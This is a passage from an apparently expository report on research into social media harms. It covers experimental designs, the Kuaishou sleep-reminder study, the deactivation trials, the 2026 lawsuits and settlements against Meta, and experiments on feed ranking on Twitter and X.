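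Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, applies this reasoning to the claim that social media damaged teenagers' mental health. The claim is about the difference between a 16-year-old who joined at 14 and one who never joined. A typical trial compares two people who joined years ago, one of whom has just taken three weeks off. Such a trial could miss a lasting harm, such as a habit of comparing oneself with others, which might form quickly at 14 and survive a short break at 16. Felton also allows that a trial could overstate the harm, if a break lifts someone's mood only while it is new.

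Small effects in short trials are only weak evidence against large long-term harm, and they are not evidence for it. A critic who dismisses every small effect because the trial was too short needs evidence from another test whose result could have counted against the claim of long-term harm.

### One person or everyone

As the students' answers about TikTok suggested, quitting alone can have a very different effect from quitting together, and trials usually test only quitting alone. Suppose a pupil's well-being is 60 when the whole school uses an app, 61 if she alone quits and 66 if everyone does. Quitting alone raises her well-being by 1 point, while quitting together raises it by 6. Felton describes several ways this could happen. When a pupil quits alone, her friends may still show her posts, pass on their anxiety or make plans without her, and newspapers may still choose stories that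 will spread on the app. Quitting together can also do harm that quitting alone does not. A chess club that recruits through the app can manage if one member quits the app, but it might close if they all did.

Spillover is an effect that passes from one user to another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook let users tell their friends that they had voted. The message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes, and to another 280,000 through friends. Researchers who counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. When participants in a trial know one another, spillover also exposes the control group to part of the treatment, which usually makes the measured effect too small.

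One remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as schools or circles of friends. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has done this with software that sorts users into clusters by who interacts with whom. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kuaishou tested the same change in two ways at once, randomising individual users in one test and whole clusters in the other. Outside a company, this is harder. Felton cites a trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026) that found suggestive evidence of larger effects when people's contacts also quit, but only about a third of those contacts stayed off as asked. Cluster trials also need more participants, because pupils in one school share teachers and exam dates, so twenty schools of 1,000 pupils provide much less information than 20,000 unrelated people.

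### Staggered roll-outs

When a product reaches some places before others, researchers can estimate its effects by comparing those places, without running a trial. Suppose students' average mental-health score falls from 70 to 66 at colleges that get a new platform this year, and from 70 to 69 at colleges still waiting for it. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the platform caused the extra 3-point fall. Because nearly everyone at a college joins at about the same time, this estimate includes much of the spillover that individual trials leave out.

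Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005 is the best-known example. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used it to estimate that Facebook worsened students' mental health. Such comparisons mislead if the places that got the product first were already changing differently from the rest, and companies rarely choose their launch order at random. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the result doesn't measure the effect of engagement ranking. School phone bans and national age limits now allow similar comparisons, but pupils can still scroll at home.

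### Finding out what people are shown

An algorithm audit measures what a system displays. In an automated audit, researchers create accounts that follow a script. One account might linger on every dieting video while another scrolls past them all. If after two hours dieting makes up 40% of the first feed and 4% of the second, the platform responded strongly to lingering. Few people would linger on every dieting video, and the audit doesn't measure how many real users behave like the first account or whether the videos harmed anyone.

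Audits with real accounts don't rely on artificial, scripted behaviour. Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for real users with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. A feed may be full of angry posts simply because the user follows angry people, and the comparison shows how much the ranking added. However, people who let researchers record their screens may differ from everyone else.

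In data donation, users download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. The records can cover years of phone use, which browser extensions seldom capture. But the platform decides what goes into the file, which may list the videos a person watched but not those she was offered and skipped. Donors may also remove embarrassing items before sharing the file. Even a complete file would not show the direction of cause. If anxious teenagers watch more videos about anxiety, the videos may have made them anxious, or they may have already been anxious and looked for help.

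Researchers use matched pairs to study prices and advertisements. To test pricing, they can have two shoppers who differ only in, say, their browsing history look up the same item in the same shop at the same time. To test ad delivery, they can buy two job ads that have the same budget and target audience and differ only in the job, then check whether the platform shows them to different people.

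The main danger is mistaking ordinary variation for personal treatment. Suppose researchers testing for surveillance pricing find that shoppers with different histories see different prices in 18% of pairs. They then find different prices in 15% of pairs with identical histories, because the shop is testing prices at random. Only the remaining 3 percentage points could come from the histories. Paired ads have a similar weakness. An uneven audience shows that delivery was unequal, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the platform's predictions caused this or rival advertisers outbid the researcher for some groups.

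### Companies' own documents

Companies can run better experiments than anyone outside because they have millions of users, exact records and no need for volunteers. The public learns of the results mainly through leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own announcements. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. According to Moehring and colleagues, internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen show the same pattern. This is strong evidence about what attracts engagement, but not about how the posts affect readers.

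Such documents can mislead because people choose which parts to make public. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that have no effect. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about five will appear to have an effect by chance, some harmful and some beneficial. A whistle-blower could leak the harmful results and the press office could publish the beneficial ones, and both sets of results would be genuine. Lawyers can mislead in the same way by quoting a few lines from a long document. To prevent this, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the results of all their long-term holdout experiments and let an independent party audit them.

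### The sleep campaign that raised late-night use

Most of these designs treat the recommender as fixed, but it learns from what users do during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a case from one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users.

The platform wanted to discourage late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers in a friendly way that it was time to sleep. For about a week from 29 April 2022, the platform gave these clips a boost for a random 10% of users. Whenever one of them was on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking used

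score of a reminder = usual score + *b*

where *b* is a fixed bonus whose size the platform never disclosed. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear without guaranteeing it, and stopped for each user after the first one. A typical feed showed about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one in 400.

The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group. Reminders reached 18.5% of the treatment group and, through the normal ranking, 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the large majority who never saw a reminder. Late-night use rose by 0.057 standard deviations. Dividing that by the 16.2-point difference in exposure gives 0.35 standard deviations for compliers (users who saw a reminder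 only because they were in the treatment group), whose late-night use nearly doubled.

The increase continued after the boost ended. The researchers also calculated the intention-to-treat effects week by week, which gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself:

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
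| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear difference |

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. In their account, the usual feedback loop had kept celebrity videos and similar entertainment out of some users' feeds, and the reminders supplied the missing evidence that these users liked them. In the researchers' model, the platform has an estimate *m* of a user's taste for some kind of video, while the true taste is *θ*. New evidence moves the estimate a fraction *ω* of the way towards the truth, and the platform changes the feed only if

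*ω* × |*θ* − *m*| > *Δ*

where *Δ* is the smallest change worth making. Suppose *m* is 0.30, *θ* is 0.50 and *Δ* is 0.05. Ordinary scrolling provides weak evidence, with *ω* at 0.1, so the estimate moves by 0.02 and nothing happens. If the campaign raises *ω* to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.10 and the feed changes. The threshold is a simplification, and nobody measured it on the platform.

The feeds changed roughly as this explanation predicts. The more often a category had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign, the more its share grew. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and current affairs by 1.3%. Live-stream viewing, which this recommender does not control, stayed the same, and total use did not change among people who never opened the app at night.

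Users became slightly more likely to watch almost everything they were shown, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been especially large for celebrity-related videos. The researchers take the broad increase as a sign that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category, but they can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the app in general.

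Random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the researchers inferred the retraining from the feeds and did not observe the model's updates. Some details fit that inference less well. The share of celebrity videos grew by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, far less than the share of games. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but they are too imprecise to distinguish these users from the rest. Because one recommender learns from both groups, the control group's feeds may have shifted too, in which case the real effect was larger than measured.

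The study did not measure sleep or well-being, so the extra hours may have been enjoyable, exhausting or both. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell very slightly in the treatment group. That result is statistically weak, but it suggests some people may have taken the celebrities' advice.

Other experiments can also retrain a recommender. When a browser extension rearranges someone's feed for six months, they click on different posts, and the recommender learns from those clicks. By the end, the difference between the groups may partly reflect what the recommender has learned about them, as well as the researchers' changes.

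## Mental health and the addiction trials

The most public dispute about social media is whether it damages mental health, and by 2026 it had reached American juries. The largest experiments on the question are two trials that Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 US presidential election. They compared six weeks off Facebook or Instagram with one week off. The Instagram trial had 15,585 participants, somewhat fewer than the Facebook trial. All participants in both trials were adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

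After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, choosing from five answers between "never" and "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. These are the gains from staying away, in standard deviations (SD):

| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
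| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |

These are effects on compliers, the people who stayed away because of the money. The intention-to-treat effects on the index are about 0.052 and 0.037.

All eight estimates are in the same direction, but some are less certain than others. Chance could easily explain the differences in anxiety. The trials also covered 61 main outcomes, most of them political, so a few could look significant by chance. After the researchers adjusted for this, the Facebook gain on the index remained clear, but the Instagram gain no longer met their threshold.

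### Two readings of 0.060

To one person deciding whether to quit, a gain of 0.060 SD looks tiny. A randomly chosen person who stayed off Facebook would be better off than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if quitting had no effect. Quitting would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The gain in happiness is equivalent to five people in every hundred changing their survey answer from happy "sometimes" to happy "often", with everyone else's answers unchanged.

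The same effect may matter more to a health official, who has to consider a whole population. If emotional state is normally distributed, about 6.7% of people score at least 1.5 SD below average. If quitting raised everyone's score by 0.060 SD, only about 5.9% would still be that far below the original average. The difference is roughly 7 people in every 1,000, or about a ninth of the low-scoring group. Among 100 million users, that would be about 700,000 people.

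Both calculations are correct, but the second depends more on its assumptions. If the whole gain went to people who were already cheerful, nobody would leave the low group. If it went mainly to the unhappiest, more people would leave that group than calculated. Allcott and colleagues found no clear difference in benefit between people who started with better and worse moods, which is consistent with an equal shift for everyone but does not establish it.

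Across 419 trials of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, well-being improved by an average of 0.27 SD. Quitting Facebook achieved about 22% as much, and quitting Instagram about 15%. People in the control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around election day than in September or December, and leaving either platform offset more than half of that dip. Politically active people did not benefit significantly more than others, which does not support the idea that political posts were responsible.

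### Young women on Instagram

When the researchers divided participants by age and sex, they found the largest Instagram effect among women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 SD. Under the same assumptions as before, if every woman in this group improved by that amount, about 13 in 1,000 would move out of the low group. The other three Instagram groups gained less than half as much as these women, and their results were indistinguishable from zero. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger adults.

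The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and they call them exploratory. They also divided people by how much they used the platform, how they had felt at the start and how politically engaged they were. The more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely it is that some group will stand out by chance. A test of whether the four Instagram groups differed from one another narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.062). But critics of Instagram had worried about young women in particular for years, so there was already good reason to look at this group. The result is a good reason to run another trial designed around young women, but weak grounds for a precise estimate.

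Too much time on a phone is unlikely to explain the result, because people who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones as before. Instagram seems to have been worse for these women than the apps they used instead. The usual explanation is unfavourable comparison with other people's bodies and lives, but the trial didn't measure it.

Some commentators blame social media for the decline in young people's mental health. Between 2008 and 2022, scores on a standard measure of distress worsened by 0.37 SD among Americans aged 18 to 24. For people of that age, the benefit of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large as this decline. That percentage is not an estimate of Instagram's share of the decline, because one person giving up an app for five extra weeks is very different from a whole generation taking it up over 15 years.

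### When a whole campus joins

Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 comes closer to the first of those changes. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied this staggered roll-out using a large, long-running survey of students' health. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated to be about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The harm seemed greatest among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus or outside fraternities and sororities. The economists concluded that social comparison was the most likely cause.

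This estimate is larger than either of the averages from 2020, as we would expect if a platform harms users partly through the community around them. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that we can't use the gap to measure that effect. The students of 2004 were younger than most Facebook users in 2020, and they used a directory of profiles with no feed. The study of those students is good evidence that a social network can harm a student body without a ranking algorithm.

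### Teenagers

The 2020 trials included only adults, and most students in the college study were 18 or over. Public concern is mainly about younger people, for whom the evidence on cause and effect is much weaker.

Two large studies published in 2025 each followed a group of children over several years. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, by Nagata and colleagues, tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above her own average, her depressive symptoms tended to be higher the next year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use later. A University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression.

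Comparing children with themselves over time removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a difficult home, but not of events that change both their time online and their mental health. A girl who falls out with her friends may spend more time online and also become depressed, and the pattern would look the same as harm from the app. Allcott and colleagues checked how much such problems matter by comparing their experimental results with what standard non-experimental methods would have estimated from the same participants. Those estimates were wrong, and not consistently in one direction, so there is no simple way to correct them.

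*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu et al., 2025) pooled ten studies with 4,674 participants. It found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, and no sign that longer breaks helped more. A sample of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.05 SD, so the result is compatible with the much larger 2020 trials. The finding counts against the claim that a short break transforms most people's mood, but the pooled trials cannot test whether starting social media at 12 does lasting damage, for the reasons Felton gives about trials that ask existing users to stop.

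All of this evidence concerns whole platforms or social media in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. An experiment on X that switched users between ranked and chronological feeds found no clear effect on well-being. It is therefore unclear how much, if any, of the harm in the 2020 trials came from ranking.

### Project Mercury

Meta also did its own research on the effects of quitting Facebook. Public knowledge of this research comes from a November 2025 court filing by Motley Rice, a law firm that represents school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) gives the filing's account and Meta's reply.

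According to the filing, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study in 2020 code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then called off further work and internally attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the conduct of tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

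Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotations. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

Meta's objection to the method is plausible. People who have read for years that Facebook makes its users miserable may report feeling better without it simply because they expect to. The academic trials of the same year were designed to reduce this problem and still found an improvement, which makes the direction of the Mercury result believable. But the published account gives no sample size or effect size, so we can't tell from Mercury whether the harm was large.

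Its importance lies in what Meta knew and said. A company that distrusts an alarming pilot study can correct the flaws and repeat it, but the plaintiffs allege that Meta chose to stop. The academic trials complicate this account, because Meta helped run them in the same year and had given up the right to block their publication. But their results on mood did not appear until April 2025. Congress would also have learned little about teenage girls from a study in which Facebook users in general took a week's break, unless the study had recruited enough girls.

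### The verdicts of March 2026 and what followed

Two juries found against Meta, on 24 and 25 March 2026, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. In a suit brought by the state of New Mexico, the jury returned a $375 million verdict. Law360's *BREAKING: Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that the jury found Meta had hidden the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health. In Los Angeles, the jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and awarded $6 million.

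Both companies asked the Los Angeles judge for a new trial, or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported, and so did YouTube. The $6 million verdict stands, but a higher court may reverse it.

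In the second stage of the New Mexico case, a judge considered the state's claim of public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as its health, and states have long used such claims against polluters. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge likened Meta's platforms to factories. On 6 August the judge ordered the company to pay a further $567 million. *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026) describes the money as funding for a programme to address the youth mental health crisis. A separate New Mexico judgment in October, for $25 billion, concerned the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, not mental health.

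The largest case, against Meta, opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in August. Twenty-nine states had sued the company in 2023, and four of them took part in this first trial. They accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety.

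The jury never reached a decision. On 26 August, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, lists the changes that Meta promised to make for young users:

- a hard daily time limit, with pauses during use
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
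- stronger checks on age and easier controls for parents
- limits on features that invite comparison, such as counts of likes
- content controls against bullying and harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm

The federal judge has since approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Most of these promises change the features around the feed. The content controls limit what the feed can show, but none of the promises requires Meta to stop ranking the remaining posts by predicted engagement.

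Cases brought by individuals have also ended early. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial. YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him. The next Los Angeles trial was to hear two plaintiffs, known in court as K.D.B. and S.J., who blamed Meta and Snap for features such as endless scrolling. Meta settled with both in October, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Snap followed on 2 November, while lawyers were still choosing the jury, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

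### One plaintiff and a whole population

A jury in a personal injury case has to decide what happened to one person. The plaintiff must usually persuade the jury that the company more likely than not behaved wrongly, and that this more likely than not contributed to her injury. California courts normally ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. An injury can have several such factors, so a jury may find a company liable even if it believes that bullying or trouble at home also contributed.

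A finding about a population does not settle whether an app harmed a particular person, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed without a certain app, and that 120 do with it. If the app never prevents a case, it causes 20 of the 120 cases. That is a serious public health problem, but a jury with only these numbers should reject any particular depressed teenager's claim, because the chance that the app made the difference for her is only about 17%. She needs evidence about herself, such as medical records, the timing of her symptoms, what the app showed her and what her family noticed.

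Conversely, an app can harm some people without changing the average. Suppose a different app causes 20 cases of depression and prevents 20 others by connecting lonely teenagers with friends. The total stays at 100, and even a perfect trial would find no average effect on depression. One of the 20 people it harmed could still sue and deserve to win. A null result in a trial and a verdict for an individual plaintiff can therefore both be correct.

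Verdicts also can't be used to estimate harm across the population. Courts try a few test cases, called bellwethers, so that both sides can see how juries respond before negotiating over the rest. The plaintiffs believe they suffered serious harm and found lawyers willing to argue it, so they aren't typical of teenagers on Instagram. Multiplying $6 million by the number of those teenagers would overstate the total harm.

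The New Mexico jury instead considered what Meta had concealed. A company can mislead the public about a risk of any size, so the $375 million does not measure the harm. Settlements are even harder to interpret. Meta had said in court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or even impossible. It settled for about 1.2% of that, or roughly a month of its 2025 revenue, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, avoided testifying. A company might accept those terms whether or not it believed the accusations.

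The trials have still produced useful evidence. Plaintiffs can force companies to hand over internal documents, and witnesses have to answer questions under oath. Researchers had no other way to learn about Project Mercury. But when a case settles early, the other side publicly challenges fewer of these documents.

Plaintiffs also focus on features the company built, such as endless scrolling and notifications, because Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users write. Features and posts are harder to separate in research than in court. Endless scrolling would not hold a user for long if the posts bored her, and a single post about extreme dieting probably does less damage than fifty in a row. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to vary the scrolling, the ranking and the posts separately.

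### The dispute over "addiction"

Plaintiffs, politicians and many users describe social media as addictive, but some psychologists think the word is wrong for most of the people it is applied to. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research, but it does not include social media addiction. Besides heavy use, clinicians generally look for signs that a person has lost control, feels distress when she can't use the thing, and carries on while it seriously damages her work, health or relationships.

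Researchers often measure social media addiction with questionnaires adapted from those for other addictions. The items ask, for example, how often people think about social media, whether they use it to forget their problems and whether they have failed to cut down. In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*, Satchell and colleagues (2021) tested this approach by rewording such items to ask about time spent with friends in person. The usual scoring rules classified 69% of their respondents as addicted to their friends. Social media addiction questionnaires may therefore also classify ordinary use as addiction.

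The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) think that most heavy use is habit. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, they report that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, while only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. They also found that users prompted to think of their own behaviour as an addiction felt less able to control it. If that is right, a campaign telling teenagers that they are addicts could make it harder for them to cut down.

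These are good reasons to distrust headlines about a generation of addicts, but they are a weaker defence of the companies. Two per cent of 100 million users is 2 million people, and a sample of adults is weak evidence about 13-year-olds. The lack of a formal diagnosis isn't conclusive either, since psychiatrists moved gambling into the same category as drug addictions only in 2013, long after casinos had begun to ruin people. The economists who found that most users would set limits on their own apps defined addiction more loosely, as habit plus a self-control problem. Addiction in that sense is common and usually mild, while clinical addiction is probably rare.

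Whether heavy use is called an addiction or a habit matters less for deciding what companies should change than it does in court. A teenager who habitually checks Instagram forty times a day would benefit from silenced notifications during lessons, whether or not a psychiatrist would call her addicted. If she were clinically addicted, she would probably also need treatment, which a time limit or a chronological feed would not provide.

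## Hostile content and political attitudes

Most of the mental-health evidence concerns whole platforms, but researchers who study politics have examined the ranking by itself, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on Twitter, now X, in 2023 and 2024. Their results seem to conflict. On Twitter the ranking promoted hostile posts, and on X it changed people's opinions, but removing it for Facebook users had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

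### What Twitter's ranking added

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also asked whether the tweet was political and, if so, whether it was hostile to the other side.

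The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets (0.27 SD), though a little happier (0.12 SD). They felt worse about the opposing side after reading ranked political tweets (0.17 SD). The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings by whether users come back.

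These figures are fractions of the spread of ratings in the chronological set, so the 0.47 measures how much angrier the posts were, not how much anyone's politics or temper changed. It can't be compared with the 0.060 SD gain in mood from quitting Facebook.

The users' own choice of accounts cannot explain the gap, because the comparison was with a chronological baseline. The readers' interpretation of the tweets probably does not explain it either, since a language model that labelled the same tweets gave similar results. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past.

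Overall, Twitter users said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. They wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones, by 0.18 SD.

### A feed built on what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more. Each person's stated-preference feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets from their twenty or so. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and was less partisan and less hostile.

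Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Suppose Dana's ranked feed contains four hostile tweets, two attacking her party and two attacking its opponents. She says she doesn't want the first two and is happy to see more of the others. Her new feed has half as much hostility, but all of it is aimed at people she already opposes. In the study, the new feed was no better than the ranked one at improving how readers felt about the other side.

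This cost may be avoidable. Readers could give only three answers, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show more tweets from the reader's own side than the other two feeds. The test was also harsh, because the ranking had picked half of the twenty tweets for engagement. The twenty may have included few civil posts from the other side, but a platform could have found more among millions of tweets.

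### Turning X's ranking on

An audit of this kind describes posts and people's immediate reactions to them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week trial, run in the summer of 2023, that tested whether ranking changes what people think. The polling company YouGov recruited 4,965 active American users of X and paid them a few dollars to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological.

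Before the trial, 76% of these people had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had been using the chronological feed. That made two experiments possible at once. Among the 1,206 people who began with a chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to ranking with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who began with a ranked feed, they compared those who gave it up with those who kept it. These are the intention-to-treat effects, in standard deviations:

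| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| All political views, towards the right | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
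| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The share of people who called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%, and the share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all the change, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

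Political opinions can shift without any change in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. An independent who comes to think inflation matters more than health care has moved to the right, but her feelings about Democrats may be the same as before.

Some participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. The liberal share rose less, from 32.0% to 33.0%, but liberal posts were more common in both feeds, perhaps because the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The feeds differed more in who was posting, with the share from news organisations falling from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked one and the share from political activists rising from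 21.5% to 27.3%.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

People who switched off the ranked feed moved 0.017 SD to the right, with a margin of error, inferred from the published figures, of less than 0.05 SD either way. If leaving the feed had simply reversed the effect of joining it, they would have moved about 0.12 SD to the left, so the asymmetry is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

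Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people follow. If a user likes what a stranger posts in her ranked feed, she may follow the account, and its posts then appear in her chronological feed too. When she turns the ranking off, she still follows the accounts she found through it.

The researchers checked the follow lists of 2,387 participants. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had switched to ranking followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed with the chronological feed. They were also more likely to follow political activists, with the whole increase coming from conservative ones. Their follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change. Their chronological feeds would now contain a larger share of posts from conservative accounts, up 9 percentage points from roughly 15% to 24%. Among people who had switched the ranking off,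 neither the follow lists nor the political make-up of the chronological feed changed clearly.

This is good evidence that ranking has a lasting effect on whom users follow, but those follows are unlikely to explain all of the change in attitudes. Only 3.7 more people in every 100 followed a conservative account, while 7.4 more took a negative view of Zelensky, so posts from accounts they didn't follow probably changed some views directly. People may also keep an opinion whatever they see afterwards. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to turn the ranking off and also remove the accounts that users had followed because of it.

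Another possibility is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Users have to seek out the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting each group to resemble the other on such traits left the results much the same, but it could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a dislike of being steered by an algorithm.

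If Gauthier and colleagues are right, researchers can't treat a null result from switching ranking off as evidence that the ranking never had an effect. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues may also have missed part of the ranking's influence, because it used a chronological feed as its baseline and the ranking had already helped decide whom participants followed. For the same reason, a law entitling everyone to a chronological feed would do less than its supporters might hope for people who have used a ranked one for years.

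### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

The trial ran on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, with 1,256 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features. These included animosity towards the other party, support for political violence or for undemocratic practices, opposition to any cooperation between the parties, and a biased reading of the facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as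 hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

After three days of normal use, the extension began rearranging some people's feeds and continued for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team removed no posts because they were wary of concerns about censorship. In the other experiment, with 529 participants, the extension took hostile posts that fitted the reader's own politics from other participants' feeds and added them to the reader's feed, which raised exposure by 23%.

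The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who had seen less hostility were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with three years or more of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. The comparison gives a sense of their size, but nobody knows whether changes measured one day after a week-long trial would last as the long-term rise has.

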